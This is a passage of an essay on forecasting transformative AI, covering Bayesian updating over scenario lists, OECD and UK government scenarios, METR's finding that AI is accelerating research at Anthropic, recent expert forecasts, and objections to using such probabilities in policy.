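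Evidence can also make the effect of a split larger. If the sceptic splits the three slow-adoption and halt scenarios into six instead of splitting the plateaus, the probability of transformative AI is 23% before the evidence and 41% after it. The gap from the original list grows from 7 points to 14. Splitting the plateaus mattered less because the evidence counted against them and removed most of the extra weight. The evidence counts much less against slow adoption, so the extra weight there remains.

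A second finding with the same likelihoods would bring the probability of transformative AI to 71% with the original list and 70% with eight plateaus. These figures hold only if the two findings are independent within each scenario. Several news stories about one study are a single piece of evidence, and a forecaster who updates on each story separately will become far too confident.

### Official scenarios rarely come with probabilities

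Governments already plan with lists of AI scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four. It is a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios differ partly in the longest software tasks that AI could complete at least half the time in mid-2030, measured by how long a human expert would need.

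| Scenario | Task length in 2030 | Assumption | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | AI reaches double its 2025 level and stops | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 24 days | The length keeps doubling at its 2025 rate | Computer chips under Moore's law |
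| Progress accelerates | More than a month | Each doubling takes 10% less time | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, and conclude that the evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out any of the four scenarios. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected something like the second or third scenario but considered a wide range plausible. Hobbs and colleagues also note that progress could stay fast until 2027 and then stop, so the four scenarios don't divide the possibilities cleanly.

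These scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, so they leave open what happens by 2040. Some of the experts expected slow progress until 2030 and human-level AI in a later decade. Counting the scenarios doesn't help, because the transformative share is one in four if only acceleration qualifies and two in four if "progress continues" does too.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence written for governments, uses the OECD's scenarios. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarises them as four possible futures. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026*, lists three, combining slowing and reaching a plateau into one. A reader who weighted the futures equally would give acceleration a 25% probability from the first summary and 33% from the second.

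The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five scenarios but does not assess how likely they are. Its method, first used in 2023, started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Choosing scenarios for diversity makes sense in a planning exercise, but it means that the number of scenarios of each kind is no guide to how probable that kind is. The office also says the five can overlap and leave out any action by the British government.

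The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a panel of experts for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. These estimates can serve as starting weights, and the institute can ask again when new evidence appears. The experiments on listing suggest that the estimates may lean somewhat towards a third for each scenario.

### What METR found at Anthropic

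The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

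The main measurement is an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

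*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no shortage of data or computing power holding Anthropic back. But METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. The acceleration might also be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade.

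Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster should therefore ask how likely such a report would be even in a plateau scenario. Some plateaus also begin only in 2028 or later, and in those worlds AI could easily be speeding up research today. The answer matters a good deal in the illustrative example:

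| Likelihood of the evidence in a plateau scenario | Probability of transformative AI after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 41% |

How far the report should change someone's views also depends on what they expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised and changed his views only slightly. Bayes' rule supports both reactions. Someone who had given the finding a 90% chance can raise a scenario's probability by at most a ninth, for example from 30% to about 33%, while someone who had given it a 20% chance could raise that probability much further.

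METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is about the pace of research, and it doesn't imply that Anthropic's models are about to cause a disaster. METR, a nonprofit, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but it also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

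### The plateaus that have lost weight

Recent evidence weighs against the OECD's stalled scenario, in which AI can still do only four-hour software tasks in 2030. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks AI can do rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling roughly every three months, compared with every seven months in the OECD paper's scenario of continued progress. In the stalled scenario, AI can also do only some university-level mathematics, but in 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

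These results don't rule out a narrower kind of plateau. Hobbs and colleagues describe one, "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which AI gets much better at coding and proving theorems but the improvement doesn't carry over to other work. Mathematical proofs are quite likely in that scenario, so they count against it much less than against a general halt. METR's evidence from Anthropic has the same weakness, since it comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

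Measurements of task length don't rule it out either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are much tidier than most paid work. The human times come from people new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and someone familiar with the project might be much faster. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Its measurements are also unreliable above 16 hours, so the software tasks that showed rapid improvement are becoming less useful for measuring further progress.

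Better evidence about the narrow plateau would come from AI's performance on tasks that have unclear goals, involve dealing with other people and can't be checked automatically. If AI improved at these tasks as fast as it has at coding, the narrow plateau would lose most of its weight. It would deserve more weight if AI stayed poor at them for several years while its mathematics kept improving.

### Slow adoption, shortages and bans

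AI research can speed up while most of the economy changes slowly. In his list of opinions on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through the jobs where they were useful, but he notes that AI has spread faster so far and could do much of its own installation. He expects regulation to be the main cause of a long delay.

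If AI reached the first milestone in 2034, his median date, and the delay were ten years, it would do half of knowledge work only in 2044. That would miss a 2040 deadline if transformative AI must already have changed the economy, but AI could still meet the deadline under Karnofsky's detailed definition, which is based on what AI can do at about the cost of a human. We can infer little about this delay from the Anthropic evidence, so the slow-adoption scenario keeps most of its weight.

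Energy and chips could also slow progress. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year, while the electrical power needed for training has grown 2.3-fold a year and the cost of the computing has grown 2.8-fold. At that rate, the cost would be about 170 times as high after five years, so investors would have to keep seeing very large returns. The estimates they cite suggest that developers can keep expanding at this pace until about 2030, when electricity is likely to become a constraint.

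METR's finding makes such a shortage less decisive, since the pace at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in computing power. But researchers still need chips to test their ideas, and they will have more experiments to run if AI proposes more ideas. METR's 2026 measurements don't rule out a shortage in 2030.

A political halt is harder to weigh, because rapid progress might cause one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September 2026 to improve AI more slowly. Members of the US Congress have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, but the ban has not become law. Evidence of acceleration may be about as likely in a world heading for a ban as in one heading for transformative AI. If the slow-adoption and halt scenarios in the example all had a likelihood of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the probability of transformative AI would rise only to 46%.

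Alexander puts a 15% chance on a well-designed pause if the United States decided today that it wanted one and opened negotiations with China. The overall chance of such a pause is lower, because the United States may never try. If there were a 20% chance of its trying, the overall chance would be 3%. That figure leaves out a clumsy ban that satisfies nobody but works, as well as halts that follow a disaster. Alexander sees a 50% chance of an AI-related disaster or near-disaster, as frightening as the September 11 attacks, before humans lose the ability to stop AI. But a halt of two or three years would only postpone transformative AI, possibly to a date still before 2040.

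### The newest forecasts

The forecasts below are for different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. Cotra (2026) extrapolates METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, but does not present the extrapolation as a settled prediction.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
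| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Near-full automation of Anthropic's internal research | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence, if the acceleration keeps compounding | Within a year, on a naive extrapolation |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Forethought | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Forethought | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human | Median 2032 |
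| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

Kokotajlo's and Patel's medians and Ord's broad forecast for transformative AI all predate METR's report. Cotra thinks a naive reading of the report points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, have projected.

Legg's forecast, which he called provisional, is the most striking of these, but it concerns what AI will be able to do, not how it will affect the world. People who accept it can still disagree widely about transformative AI, because they also have to estimate the chance that such AI changes the world by a chosen date. If that chance were 60% by 2040, Legg's number would imply at least a 39% probability of transformative AI by then, before adding cases where minimal AGI arrives later. If the chance were 20%, it would imply at least 13%.

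Cotra's argument starts from the fact that better methods are only one source of progress in AI, and more computing power is another. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, these matter equally, so that

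pace of new methods = √(labour × experimental computing power).

With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. This roughly matches the 12-fold gain that Anthropic employees informally reported. If more capable AI then speeds up researchers further, progress could compound very quickly.

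The agreement between the two figures is weaker support than it looks, because people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the developers believed the tools had helped. Two other sets of trials found gains of 26% and 30%. All these trials used much weaker tools than Anthropic has now, so they don't refute a large gain. The tenfold estimate also depends on the model. The gain would have to be larger if labour mattered less than computing power, and could be smaller if it mattered more.

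Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A doubling of the pace at one company is evidence that AI has begun to help substantially, but much weaker evidence that each further improvement will bring a larger one, which the one-year extrapolation requires.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate risk from past car crashes, and a physicist can sometimes calculate it from a well-tested theory. Nobody can do either for human extinction caused by AI, so the published figures are personal judgments. A good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't show that someone can predict something that has never happened.

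Part of this applies to transformative AI, which is also unprecedented. Forecasts of advanced AI have been unstable too. A graph in Forethought's essay shows that, within five years, the average forecast on the site Metaculus for the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. New evidence can justify a large change, but a policy based on the first number would have looked badly mistaken by the end of that period.

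The objection is weaker for transformative AI than for extinction because people can check some predictions along the way. The OECD's scenarios implied different task lengths, and anyone who put most of their weight on the scenario in which progress stalled could see within months that it was failing. Forecasters can also predict the pace of research, revenue or the share of working hours in which people use AI, and compare their predictions with the results. Accurate predictions would be some evidence of skill, but mostly at forecasting technical progress rather than how fast hospitals and factories will change, so forecasts of adoption remain harder to trust.

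Very small probabilities are also much harder to test than middling ones. If a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens, that is fairly good evidence that 1% was too high, because a correct 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. By contrast, around 20 cases are usually enough to tell a 30% chance from a 60% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore counts more heavily against Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% for transformative AI by 2043 than against a forecast near even odds.

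Another reply is that governments cannot avoid acting on some probability, even if they never write it down. For example, a programme might cost $1 billion and prevent $20 billion of damage if transformative AI arrived by 2040. On average, it would pay for itself if the probability of arrival by then were above 5%. A government that rejects the programme because of its cost is acting as if the probability were lower. The government doesn't need a precise figure, because 21%, 30%, 51% and 56% all lead to the same decision.

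This reply doesn't work for every policy. If a ban on advanced AI would be worthwhile only when the probability is above 40%, then whether it is 30% or 56% determines whether to impose the ban, and nobody can estimate the probability that precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor are most worried about burdensome restrictions of this kind. They prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever happens, and the Government Office for Science likewise wants officials to use its scenarios to find such measures.

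Preparing for several futures reduces the need for exact probabilities, but governments still have to choose which futures to prepare for. When the office cut its 32 combinations to 13, it judged the other 19 too implausible or incoherent to plan for. That was a judgment about probability, and outsiders could have challenged it more easily if the office had published numerical probabilities.
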